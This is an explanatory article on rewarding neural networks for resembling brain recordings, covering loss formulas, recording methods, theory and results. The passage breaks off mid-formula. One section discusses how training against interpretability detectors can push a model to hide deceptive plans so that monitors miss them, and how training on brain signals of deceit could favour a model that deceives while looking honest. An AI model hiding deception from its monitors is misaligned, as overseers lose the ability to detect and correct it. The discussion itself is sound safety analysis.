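# Training neural networks to resemble brains: loss terms built from biological responses and what they achieve

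## What it means to reward a network for resembling a brain

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by adjustable numerical weights. Training sets these weights, usually by rewarding only the network's final answers. A network that sorts photographs, for example, is rewarded for the right label regardless of the internal activity that produced it. Some researchers also reward internal activity that resembles the recorded responses of an animal's or a person's neurons to pictures, sentences or sounds. Others use no recordings and instead reward a general property of brains, such as sparse firing (few neurons active at any moment) or short connections. Researchers hope that such networks will gain some strengths of biological perception, especially its reliability when the input is noisy, distorted or unfamiliar.

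The practice has several names. It is commonly called neural regularisation when a network learns from recordings alongside its main task. Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, prefer the term brain distillation, where the learner gets both examples of the task and measurements from a biological expert at it. They describe the gains reported so far as modest and hard to interpret.

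### A loss with two terms

A loss function scores a network's performance as a single number, which is higher when the network does worse. For classifying images, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

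A regulariser is an extra term in the loss that scores something other than the answers. The most familiar one adds up the squares of all the weights, so that large weights cost something. Such terms are useful because a big network can usually fit its training examples in many different ways, which then behave differently on new inputs, and the extra term tips the choice among them. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, considered the usual regularisers rather nonspecific, and used recordings from mice to build a more pointed one. Their loss has the form on which most of this field relies:

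total loss = task loss + α × resemblance loss

The resemblance loss is small when the network's internal activity is close to the brain's. The number α, which the experimenter picks, sets how much task performance the network may give up for a closer match. Each weight w then changes at every step by

−η × (∂ task loss/∂w + α × ∂ resemblance loss/∂w),

where η is the step size. If both derivatives have the same sign, the recordings push the weight the way the task was pushing it anyway. If they have opposite signs, α decides. Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, write the sum as (1 − λ) × task loss + λ × resemblance loss, which is the same trade-off with α equal to λ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0 the recordings play no part, and at λ = 1 the network learns nothing else.

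The two terms can use different images. In the study by Pirlot and colleagues, the images that neuroscientists had shown to the monkeys had no labels, so the classification term used CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small labelled photographs, and the resemblance term used the 956 images for which recordings existed. Because there were so few of these, the training program ran through them 20 times for every pass through the photographs. The resemblance term can also be switched off partway through training. The training runs in *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019) lasted 100 passes, and in the main experiment the weight on the neural data dropped to zero after the tenth.

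Language and speech models usually get the two kinds of training in sequence. Researchers take a model already trained on huge amounts of text or audio and fine-tune it to predict brain recordings of people reading or listening, a procedure known as brain-tuning. In either case, the finished network takes ordinary inputs and gives ordinary outputs, without needing any brain recordings.

### What a recording measures

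A fine electrode in the cortex measures the voltage around its tip with millisecond precision. In *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, Logothetis (2012) separates three signals in that voltage: the spikes (brief electrical pulses) of a single isolated neuron, the pooled spikes of a small population within 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres, and slower fluctuations that reflect activity around the synapses of neurons up to 3 millimetres away. So an electrode "site" in a published dataset may represent several neurons. The monkey data that Pirlot and colleagues used came from Utah arrays, small grids of electrodes that record roughly 100 neurons at a time, all sensitive to one part of the visual field.

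Two-photon calcium imaging gives up some of that speed to record more neurons. When a neuron fires, calcium flows in and makes a fluorescent marker inside the cell glow, and a microscope measures the glow cell by cell. Li and colleagues recorded about 8,000 neurons at once this way. They chose mice largely because the genetic tools for such recording are available in mice, although mouse vision is less sophisticated than primate vision.

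Sources disagree about how far electrodes have caught up. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) say that Neuropixels, a newer type of probe, can record from tens of thousands of neurons simultaneously. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long survey of what neuroscience could offer AI, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) extrapolated from published recordings and expected electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons to become commonplace only in 2035. The larger figure probably describes exceptional experiments. The four studies of image classifiers that Mineault and colleagues tabulate used far fewer neurons. Three used between 102 and 458 monkey neurons, and the fourth was the mouse study by Li and colleagues.

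Most data from humans are coarser. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which changes with local brain activity, about every two seconds. Its smallest unit is the voxel, a small block of tissue. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* puts the contents of a voxel at about a million brain cells, while Mineault and colleagues say tens of thousands of neurons. Differences in voxel size may explain much of that gap, since a cube with 3-millimetre sides holds 27 times as much tissue as one with 1-millimetre sides. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage at the scalp with millisecond precision, but each electrode blends activity from centimetres of cortex.

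A network that resembles fMRI recordings therefore does not directly resemble neurons. Suppose that exactly half the neurons in a voxel fire for edges leaning left and the other half for edges leaning right. The voxel responds equally to both, and a network whose units ignore tilt altogether could match it perfectly. Mineault and colleagues note more generally that a wide variety of models account for fMRI data equally well. A second problem would remain even with finer voxels. Logothetis describes experiments in which the blood-oxygen response stayed at full strength while spiking was entirely absent, and he concludes that the signal reflects a region's input and internal processing more than its output. The signal can also fail to distinguish excitation from inhibition. A unit's activity is what it passes on to the next layer, so it corresponds more closely to spikes than to the blood-oxygen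 response.

All recordings are also noisy. An animal's neurons respond differently when it sees the same picture twice, so no model can predict every response exactly. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that variation.

### From predicting the visual cortex to training for the match

The early work concerns vision and refers often to three brain areas. Neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, respond mostly to edges at particular places and angles. V4 lies midway along the object-recognition pathway, and its neurons respond to more complex patterns and keep responding despite some change in an object's position or size. IT, the inferior temporal cortex, is the highest stage of that pathway, and its activity carries enough information to identify an object across large changes of view.

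Image-recognising networks resemble this hierarchy partly because their design drew on models of the visual system. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) traces the computational ideas to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who proposed that "complex" cells in V1 combine the responses of "simple" cells. Later modellers extended this scheme to higher areas, and convolutional networks derive from it. These networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image and stack the results in layers.

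Nobody had designed convolutional networks to match particular neurons. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) looked for such a match in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in monkey IT while the animals saw 5,760 images of objects on cluttered backgrounds, and ran thousands of convolutional networks on the same images. For each site, they fitted a readout, a weighted sum of a network's outputs that best reproduced the responses to some of the images, and tested it on others. Scores for how well a network's activity predicts recordings on new stimuli are called brain alignment.

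Networks that were better at naming objects were also better at predicting responses in IT. The correlation was 0.55 among networks drawn at random and 0.78 among those the researchers had optimised for the task. They then built a stronger network without fitting it to any recordings. It predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the part not due to noise), nearly double the best earlier model, and its middle layers predicted responses in V4. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* describes the same ordering in another network, where earlier layers best matched V4 and later layers best matched IT.

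If training for the task brings a network closer to the brain, perhaps training for the brain would make it better at the task. Pirlot and colleagues give this as their motivation, and the experiments of 2019 had already begun to test it. Yamins and colleagues' results offer evidence for and against the idea. A hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of the category labels predicted IT responses worse than their network did, so those responses contain structure that labels leave out, and a resemblance term could in principle supply it. But when the team selected networks for predicting IT, the best of them did not match the task performance of the best networks selected for naming objects, which predicted IT just as well. High task performance therefore implied good IT prediction more strongly than the reverse. That comparison concerned the choice of architecture, with filter weights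 drawn at random, so it does not settle what happens when recordings shape the weights themselves.

### Three kinds of loss term

Some loss terms compare a network's responses with recordings from an animal shown the same stimuli, and the loss falls as the two agree more closely. Li and colleagues compare which pairs of images evoke similar responses in the brain and in the network, while other groups fit a readout from the network that predicts the neurons' firing. All these methods need a recorded response for each stimulus, so the usable data can be limited to a few hundred images.

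Another kind of loss term matches a summary property of neural activity. Pirlot and colleagues discuss an example based on a measurement of how the responses of a large population of neurons vary across images. The joint pattern of activity that varies most has the most variance, the second has about half as much, the third about a third, and the nth about 1/n. A loss term can push a network towards the same fall-off without using any of the images the animal saw. Terms that encourage sparse firing also target a summary property.

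The remaining kind imposes a physical constraint. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and long nerve fibres take up space and use energy. A researcher can give every unit a position on an imaginary sheet and add a wiring cost, a penalty for each connection based on its strength and length. A topographic loss also uses positions, and rewards neighbouring units for responding alike, as neighbouring neurons in cortex often do. It is similar to the terms based on summary properties, but neither it nor the wiring cost needs any recordings.

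If a network trained on monkey recordings does better, the reason might be what those neurons signalled about each image, or merely that their activity has a helpful statistical shape that any lifelike data would share. Pirlot and colleagues used a shuffled control to distinguish the two, randomly reassigning the responses to the wrong images. This preserves each neuron's distribution of firing rates but destroys its relation to what the animal saw, so any benefit that remains after shuffling did not come from what the neurons signalled about each image.

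All these terms change what training rewards, whereas biologically plausible learning rules change how the weights are updated. Standard training uses backpropagation, which carries error information backwards through every layer to compute each weight's contribution to the loss. Many neuroscientists doubt that neurons could do this. Alternative rules replace that computation and can leave the loss unchanged, but nearly every network in this literature learns its resemblance term by ordinary backpropagation. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, hypothesise that the brain also optimises cost functions, and that these differ between regions and over development. Identifying those cost functions is a separate project from rewarding a network for resembling the brain that results from optimising them.

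### What would count as success

A network can match recordings closely and be no better for it. The claims made for resemblance concern six other outcomes:

- Accuracy on ordinary test data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training examples.
- Corruption robustness, which is accuracy on inputs degraded by noise, blur, altered contrast and similar damage.
- Adversarial robustness, or resistance to small changes that someone has computed in order to cause an error. People often cannot see these changes at all.
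- Transfer to new tasks, where the features a network has learned serve a purpose it did not train for, often with few new examples.
- Human-like behaviour. One test asks whether the network errs on the same inputs as people. Another shows it an image with the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, which most people call a cat.
- Interpretability, the ease with which a researcher can work out what a unit or group of units computes.

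Mineault and colleagues explain why ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. When the test images come from the same source as the training images, a network can score just as well using features that stop predicting the label when conditions change as it can using features that keep predicting it. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show which kind it uses.

A network that is robust to heavy random noise may still be vulnerable to a tiny adversarial change. Consider a classifier that scores a 32 × 32 greyscale image by a weighted sum of its 1,024 pixel values. The effects of random noise mostly cancel out in the sum, but an adversary can match the pixel changes to the weights so that they all push the score in the same direction. The adversarial change then moves the score about √1,024 = 32 times as far as typical noise of the same overall size. Real networks are not weighted sums,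 but they also have a gap between average and worst-case damage.

Making human-like errors is a separate kind of resemblance, which a network with perfect accuracy would lack, since it would make no errors. Two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images and make unrelated errors will both be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. Only agreement above 68% suggests that they process images in similar ways.

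Transfer depends on what the recorded brain area represents. Li and colleagues used greyscale pictures because mice are insensitive to the colours that matter in human vision, so matching such data gives no reason to expect better performance on a task that depends on colour. A network could also become harder to interpret as it becomes more like cortex, because many neurons respond to combinations of variables (mixed selectivity).

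Pirlot and colleagues describe early experiments in which such terms improved robustness without a clear gain in accuracy. The term based on 1/n variance made networks that read handwritten digits more resistant to adversarial changes, and a readout-based term improved robustness to corruption while leaving accuracy about the same.

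## Theoretical reasons to expect a benefit, and reasons to doubt it

The case for resemblance terms rests on three claims:

1. Many different networks fit the training data equally well, so a further constraint can select among them.
2. Brains generalise well to new situations, so their way of representing the world is a good constraint.
3. Recordings carry enough of that representation to transfer it to a network.

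The evidence for the first claim is strong. The other two are much less secure, and the case needs all three.

### Many networks fit the same data

A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many networks that score equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and the prediction of clinical risk from health records. Networks with equivalent test scores could behave very differently on real-world inputs.

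Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One network learns the shapes of the animals and another learns the colour of the ground. Both label every training photograph correctly, so the task loss does not favour either, but they would label a photograph of a cow on a beach differently. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) formalises this idea. It defines a problem as more underspecified when there are more ways to fit the training data that lead to different predictions on inputs from a different distribution.

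Something other than the data must therefore determine which network training produces. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) uses the standard term, inductive bias, for all such influences. The number of layers is one, and a resemblance term would be another. In *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* (2022), two-layer and eight-layer networks generalised differently after training on the same data.

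A network may be able to share a brain's biases without being built like one. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, learning suitable starting weights for each of several architectures gave them the same bias, which reduced the differences between them and sometimes removed them. But a bad constraint would also change how a network generalises. For example, a loss term that rewarded attention to the ground would favour a cow detector that relies on the ground rather than the cow.

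### Whether a brain's responses are the right constraint

The usual argument for copying brains is based on what animals can do. *Brain2Model Transfer* (2025) contrasts artificial networks, which typically need extensive supervision, with brains, which learn complex representations from sparse and ambiguous data. Mineault and colleagues argue that fragile features far outnumber robust ones, so a network that maximises accuracy on familiar data will probably use fragile ones. Evolution's enormous search, they add, has instead selected biases that work in real environments.

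Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, consider the hypothesis that a few principles could explain human and animal intelligence. If so, studying the inductive biases of humans and animals might help AI systems cope with unfamiliar inputs. But the biases they consider mostly concern higher-level, sequential, conscious processing, and recordings from the visual cortex of a monkey looking at a picture may capture little of that. The fact that animals generalise well does not by itself show that the responses of these neurons contain the reason.

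Datasets of neural responses leave out some likely reasons that brains see well. Many circuits in the brain are recurrent, meaning that their neurons feed signals back, so activity at one moment shapes activity at the next. Most image classifiers only pass signals forwards, and a typical dataset reduces each neuron's response to one number per picture, which omits how the response changes over time. People also see far more sharply at the centre of gaze than at the edges, and someone unsure about an object can look again from a slightly different angle. Experimenters usually train monkeys to hold their eyes still, so the data don't include this second look.

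In their 2026 roadmap, Zador and colleagues attribute the brittleness of AI systems to inadequate learning, and they treat weak interaction with the physical world as a related failing. They recommend designing body and controller together, having systems learn by predicting the results of their own actions, and combining learning on several timescales. None of these remedies involves matching recorded biological responses.

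Zador also wrote the section on evolution in the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues. He estimates that specifying every connection in a human brain could take up to 10¹⁵ bits, while the genome holds only about a gigabyte. The genome must therefore encode general wiring rules, and he argues that this compression works as a regulariser, because quirks that suit only one situation are unlikely to survive it. Animals also had to pick out predators, prey and mates against all kinds of scenery, so their visual systems give the background little weight, whereas a network without that history can mistake a cow on sand for a camel.

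A resemblance term can copy the result of a biological mechanism without copying the mechanism itself. For example, if feedback within the cortex restores a clear response to a blurred picture, a network without feedback could still learn to produce the restored response. But this would require recorded responses to blurred pictures, and most datasets contain only responses to clean ones. Mineault and colleagues name the lack of recorded responses to adversarial images as a bottleneck. It is also unclear how much of an animal's robustness is present in any one neuron, since measurements in monkeys suggest that single neurons are more fragile than the animal's behaviour. Finally, responses to a single glance don't include any benefit the animal gets from looking again.

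### How much a recording can transfer

A rough calculation shows how little information a typical dataset holds. One of the experiments that Mineault and colleagues tabulate used responses from 188 neurons in monkey IT to 2,880 images, which makes 541,440 numbers. Under the standard formula for a signal with bell-curve noise, a response carries at most

½ × log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits.

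If half of the variance is noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 and each response carries at most half a bit. The whole dataset then holds about 270,000 bits, or fewer if the neurons' responses overlap. ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, has about 11 million weights, or about 40 per bit.

Processing the recordings cannot add information to them. A table comparing the responses to every pair of images has 4.1 million entries, but all of them are computed from the same 541,440 numbers. Fitting a readout uses up some of that information. A readout from 512 units to 188 neurons has 96,256 adjustable weights, and adjusting them can improve the match without changing the network itself.

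However, the comparison with the number of weights is weaker evidence than it seems. Each CIFAR-100 label identifies one of 100 classes, so it carries at most 6.6 bits. The 50,000 labels normally used for training carry about 330,000 bits in all, and networks with millions of weights learn from them successfully. A resemblance term only has to influence which of the solutions allowed by the task the network learns, which is easier than determining every weight. For that purpose 270,000 bits could be plenty, provided that they carry relevant information. A bigger worry is that the recordings constrain the network on only 2,880 images, and its behaviour on all others depends on how the match generalises.

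The small number of neurons may also matter less than it appears. If each recorded neuron responded to an independent random mixture of all the signals in IT, the squared distance between the responses to two images, estimated from 188 neurons, would typically be wrong by √(2/188), or about 10%. The error is larger in real samples because electrodes sit close together and neighbouring neurons often respond alike.

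Mineault and colleagues used simulations to test whether robustness transfers, with an artificial network in place of the brain. They made this "teacher" robust through adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network. They then trained "student" networks on the teacher's labels, either alone or with a second term that rewarded matching the teacher's activity at three layers on clean inputs. With the smallest set of simple artificial signals, students scored 45% on altered inputs when trained on labels alone and 62% when they also matched the teacher's activity. Matching a robust teacher's responses to clean inputs can therefore make a student more robust to altered ones, at least when the experimenter can observe the teacher perfectly.

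Two other results are less encouraging. Students that received adversarial training directly scored 68%, and also matching the teacher added at most one percentage point. When the team used small photographs and added noise to the teacher's activity, the benefit of matching shrank and eventually disappeared. Real recordings are always noisy, so this is a reason to doubt that they can transfer a representation.

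Averaging the responses to four showings of each image cuts the noise variance to a quarter, but the same session then covers only a quarter as many images. Mineault and colleagues suggest using a digital twin, a network trained to predict how neurons respond to any image. It can predict responses to any number of images, without trial-to-trial noise. Extrapolating from published studies, they estimate that a twin would need about 3 hours of recording to capture 80% of a neuron's predictable variation in monkey V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in monkey V4. A single session with current probes lasts up to about four hours. These estimates are a best case because the test images resembled the training images. If the twin made errors on distorted images, the student network would learn them.

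### The safety case

Mineault and colleagues mainly want to make future autonomous AI systems safe, and fine-tuning on brain data is one of eight proposals they evaluate. Developers already train models on human behaviour, such as text and people's ratings of answers. A model can imitate behaviour through a shortcut and then fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. Process supervision addresses this by rewarding the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer, and Mineault and colleagues treat brain recordings as a possible source of such steps.

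They expect the most from recordings where behaviour is a poor guide. Moral judgements, for example, are hard to label, and a driver who avoids an accident may be unable to explain how. In other cases, researchers want to detect an internal state, such as malice or an intent to deceive, that may contradict what a person says or does. Donoso (2026), who works at a neurotechnology company, hypothesises more broadly that text is only a filtered projection of what happens in the brain, and that brain data might reveal parts of human cognition that no observable action shows.

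Mineault and colleagues think that brain data will be worth collecting only where behaviour, including people's answers to questions, cannot supply the information, or where recordings supply more of it per dollar. The second condition is hard to meet. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, and one estimate puts many other behaviours at no more than 10. In published decoding studies, the best speech result from implanted electrodes was 13.3 bits per second, and decoding text from fMRI reached about 7. Scanners are too expensive to run at large scale. Because the signals are noisy, the team also recommends recording each person for tens and ideally hundreds of hours.

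Mineault and colleagues concede that nobody has clearly shown a benefit that bears directly on safety. They cite a null result from fine-tuning language models on fMRI data about moral decisions, which they think may simply reflect too little data. *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, which reports that attempt, calls it inconclusive. Even for image classifiers, where results are better, Mineault and colleagues say there is no theory of why neural regularisation improves robustness. They also point out that most studies compare their networks with ordinary ones, though the comparison that matters for safety is with networks already trained to resist attack. They see limited scope for making networks robust by training them directly on recordings, and place more hope in understanding how brains form robust representations.

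A separate proposal in the roadmap is to work out what the brain optimises and give AI systems the same goals. The motivating example is an imaginary AI that is told to make paper clips and destroys everything else to make more. Many human rewards are homeostatic, meaning that they weaken as the need is met. For example, water is very rewarding to a thirsty person but soon stops being so as they drink. An agent with drives like these would stop making paper clips long before it had destroyed everything else.

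In an essay for Asterisk magazine, Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals, where he thinks neuroscience can still contribute most. He draws on Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two systems. A learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, starts with very little knowledge and builds a model of the world. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards. Byrnes puts roughly 96% of the brain in the learning subsystem and wants researchers to concentrate on the innate drives behind human social and moral instincts.

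If Byrnes is right, resemblance terms mostly copy the wrong part of the brain. The recordings they use come overwhelmingly from the cortex of adults, which holds what was learned, while the signals that guided the learning came from elsewhere. This matters a good deal for anyone hoping to transfer human values, but less for someone who wants a robust object recogniser, because what the adult visual cortex has learned may be exactly what such a network needs.

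Finding the brain's goals is also hard because different goals can produce equally brain-like networks. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted podcast listeners' brain responses equally well. Scores on a public benchmark of visual brain alignment have barely moved in six years, so the benchmark gives little guidance about which training goals are closer to the brain's. Human rewards also have many components and change over a lifetime. Marblestone adds that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not show how to steer a superintelligent machine.

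Human brains also have traits that are not worth copying. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own group and rely on mental shortcuts that leave them open to manipulation. They recommend copying perceptual robustness and the capacity to cooperate, and leaving the rest. Someone who understands a mechanism well enough to isolate it can do this, but a loss term that matches recordings does not separate desirable traits from undesirable ones. If a person's response to a moral dilemma reflects prejudice as well as judgement, the term rewards the network for reproducing both.

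### Matching the measure without gaining the property

A resemblance score is a proxy for properties such as robustness or human-like judgement, and training can raise the score without improving those properties. Suppose a layer has 512 units and the loss term measures how well a readout from the layer predicts a monkey's neurons. The network could use 100 units to match the monkey and the other 412 to classify photographs. It would then predict the neurons very well but still tell cows from camels by the colour of the ground. A score that compares whole layers makes this division harder, but training a network directly on a similarity score can also raise the score in unhelpful ways.

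AI safety researchers have a more general form of this worry. They use interpretability tools to try to infer what a network is computing from its internal activity. If developers penalise a network during training whenever such a tool detects a plan to deceive, training can lower the penalty either by removing these plans or by changing them into a form the tool misses. It has no way to favour the first outcome. The tool stops detecting plans in both cases, so developers can no longer use it to check for deception. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls training on such tools "the Most Forbidden Technique".

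Some people do not accept the prohibition. *Intentional Design*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes current training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and start again. Goodfire wants to steer a model while it is learning. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends studying such methods, but does not argue that leading AI companies should adopt them now.

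Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky's argument but thinks that brains avoid the problem it describes. His 2026 post, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, uses compassion as an example. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must be responding to particular activity inside a learned model of the world, much as an interpretability tool would. Yet people do not usually escape the feeling by losing track of whether their friends are suffering.

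His explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Beliefs change to predict the world better. Desires, in his simplified model, assign each thought or plan a score for how good it is, and rewards change those scores. The reward system reads the beliefs but does not directly rewrite them, so nothing pushes them into a form that the reward system can no longer read.

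Byrnes claims only that this approach is not obviously doomed. Indirect routes remain, and he thinks they help to explain why human kindness is unreliable in practice. In a later addition to the post, he describes another weakness. If the system happens to form a plan that deceives without triggering the alarm, and the plan is rewarded, the system will repeat it more often. The separation prevents rewards from directly creating such a plan but does not stop them from reinforcing one.

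Byrnes's defence does not cover ordinary neural regularisation, because the resemblance loss directly changes the weights that produce the measured activity, which his arrangement avoids. To fit his scheme, a signal derived from brain data would have to shape a system's goals while a separate loss trained its world model. Large language models have no such division, which Byrnes considers a huge difference between them and brains.

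Yudkowsky's argument also applies less strongly to an image classifier than to a deceptive agent. The classifier gains nothing by hiding its methods, and there are far fewer ways to reproduce half a million monkey responses than to avoid setting off an alarm. The realistic danger is that the classifier matches the responses only superficially. Researchers can test for this with neurons, animals and images that they kept out of training, and above all by measuring the robustness or transfer they wanted. The argument applies almost fully to the roadmap's idea of training on brain signals of intent or deceit. If deception helps a model earn its other rewards, training will favour a model that deceives while its activity looks honest.

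## How recordings are turned into a loss term

Recordings cannot be used in a loss function as they are, for two reasons. There is no way to know in advance which network unit should correspond to which neuron, and the responses are so variable that a network copying them directly would mostly copy noise. This section follows the mouse experiment by Li and colleagues step by step because it addresses both problems explicitly and most later methods change only one or two of its steps.

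### From neurons to a table of similarities

In each session, a mouse with its head held still could run on a treadmill while it saw 5,100 greyscale photographs, each for half a second. It saw 5,000 of them once and the other 100 ten times. The repeats make it possible to estimate how reliable each neuron is. Let σ² be the variance of a neuron's average response from one photograph to another (signal), and η² the variance of its response across showings of the same photograph (noise). Li and colleagues multiply all the neuron's responses by

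w = σ / η.

A neuron with σ² = 4 and η² = 1 gets a weight of 2, and one with σ² = 1 and η² = 4 gets 0.5. Later steps multiply each neuron's weighted responses to two photographs together, which squares the weight. Responses of a given size therefore count 16 times as much in the reliable neuron as in the unreliable one.

This weighting reduces the influence of noisy neurons but does not remove the noise from the others. The team could not average that noise out over repeated responses, because they recorded only one response to each of the 5,000 photographs in order to use as many different pictures as possible. Instead, they trained a small convolutional network as a digital twin of the neurons and used its predicted responses in place of the measured ones. The network received the photograph, the mouse's running speed, and the position and size of its pupil, so that it could separate the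 effects of movement from the effects of the picture. The team also multiplied each neuron's predictions by the correlation between its predicted and measured responses, so that badly predicted neurons counted for less.

The 100 repeated photographs can be used to measure how much noise the predictor removes, because averaging the mouse's responses over the repeats gives a good estimate of how similar its responses to any two of them really are. Similarities calculated from single showings had a correlation of 0.39 with that estimate, while similarities calculated from predicted responses had a correlation of 0.73. A classifier trained to match the similarities from raw responses became less robust to noise than one trained to match those from predicted responses.

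The drawback is that the classifier learns from a model of the mouse. This model has only three layers, and the loss term will leave out anything the neurons do that the model cannot capture.

The next step removes the need to pair units with neurons. Write rᵢ for the list of all the neurons' weighted responses to photograph i, and r̄ for the average list over all photographs. Then

eᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / ‖rᵢ − r̄‖ and Sᵢⱼ = eᵢ · eⱼ,

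where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as an arrow in space. Sᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows. It is 1 if the photographs evoke the same pattern of activity, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Without subtracting the average, neurons that fire strongly for every picture would make all the pictures look alike.

The resulting similarity matrix covers about 12.5 million distinct pairs of photographs. Its shape depends only on the number of photographs, so any sample of neurons and a network layer of any width yield matrices of the same shape. Li and colleagues could therefore average the matrices from eight sessions, even though the sessions recorded different cells. The averaging is reasonable because the similarities varied less between sessions, including sessions with different mice, than from one showing of a picture to the next.

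### The loss for one pair

The classifier sees the same two photographs, and the same formula applied to its units gives S_network. The loss for the pair is

[arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_brain)]²,

where arctanh(s) = ½ ln[(1 + s)/(1 − s)]. This function stretches the scale near −1 and 1. A gap between 0.1 and 0.2 costs 0.010, while an equally wide gap between 0.85 and 0.95 costs 0.33. Statisticians use the same stretch on correlation coefficients, because the stretched values are close to normally distributed.

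Suppose the network's similarity for a pair is 0.2 and the brain's is 0.6. Then arctanh(0.2) = 0.2027 and arctanh(0.6) = 0.6931. The difference is 0.4904 and its square is 0.2405. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues set the weight α to 20, so the weighted value for this pair is 4.81.

That is large compared with the task loss. A classifier that gives equal probability to each of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, the set of labelled photographs used in this experiment, has a cross-entropy of ln 10 = 2.30, and one that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.11.

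However, training responds to how fast each term changes, and the size of the terms matters only indirectly. If the network's similarity for this pair rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the weighted loss falls by 0.20. Raising the probability of a correct label from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers the cross-entropy by only 0.011. For this pair and one labelled photograph alone, the total loss would still fall slightly if that gain in similarity cut the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.74. The weight α therefore sets how much task performance training will give up for a closer match. As the match improves, the balance shifts back towards the task, because the slope of a squared difference shrinks with the difference.

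### Choosing a layer and running the training

The mouse recordings came from V1, but no principle determines which layer of an artificial network corresponds to V1. Li and colleagues left the choice to training. They calculated a similarity for each of five layers, spaced evenly through an 18-layer network, and combined them:

S_network = γ₁S₁ + γ₅S₅ + γ₉S₉ + γ₁₃S₁₃ + γ₁₇S₁₇.

The weights γ come from a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive fractions adding up to 1. All five start at 0.2 and change during training along with everything else.

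The weights usually collapsed, with one layer ending near 1 and the rest near 0. At α = 2 and α = 4, layer 5 had the largest final weight in every run. At α = 16 it was layer 5 in two runs and layer 9 in the third, and at α = 32 it was layer 1 in one run and layer 5 in the other. It was never one of the two deepest candidates. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to competition, since training keeps improving whichever layer is ahead, and say the layer that ends up on top is usually the easiest to adjust. This is slightly worrying, because matching the brain at that layer may change the network's behaviour least. With two or three runs per setting, the pattern is only suggestive.

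Other teams choose the layer beforehand. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) used a layer that earlier work had found best for predicting monkey V1. In either case, the resemblance loss directly changes only the weights up to the matched layer, and the task loss alone trains everything after it.

In each training step, Li and colleagues process a batch of labelled photographs to get the task loss, then a batch of image pairs to get the similarity loss, and update the weights with the combined gradient. Both batches contain the same number of images, so training takes about twice as long as usual, roughly 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor. The slowdown was larger in *Monkey upload*, where Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) matched a small network to monkey recordings from V1, V4 and IT, with a separate layer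 and a separate weight for each area. A pass through the training data took 14 seconds without recordings, 49 with one area and 77 with all three.

### Predicting neurons with a readout

A resemblance loss can also ask for the neurons' responses directly. Let X be a table of the layer's activity, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same kind of table for the neurons. A linear readout is a table of weights B, and its squared-error loss is

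‖Y − XB‖²,

the sum of all the squared differences between measured and predicted responses. Training adjusts B and the network together. The alternative is a correlation loss, 1 − r, where r is the correlation between a neuron's predicted and measured responses across images. It also appears in work on language models. Squared error gives more influence to neurons whose responses vary a lot, while a correlation loss treats every neuron equally and ignores the scale of the predictions.

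Safarani and colleagues also began with a denoising step. They trained a predictor on spike counts from 458 monkey neurons and used it to generate responses to every image in their classification set. This gave them a target for each of 100,000 labelled photographs, so the task and the brain data no longer needed different images. They also let training set the balance between the two terms:

L_task / σ_c² + L_neural / (2σ_n²) + ln σ_c + ln σ_n,

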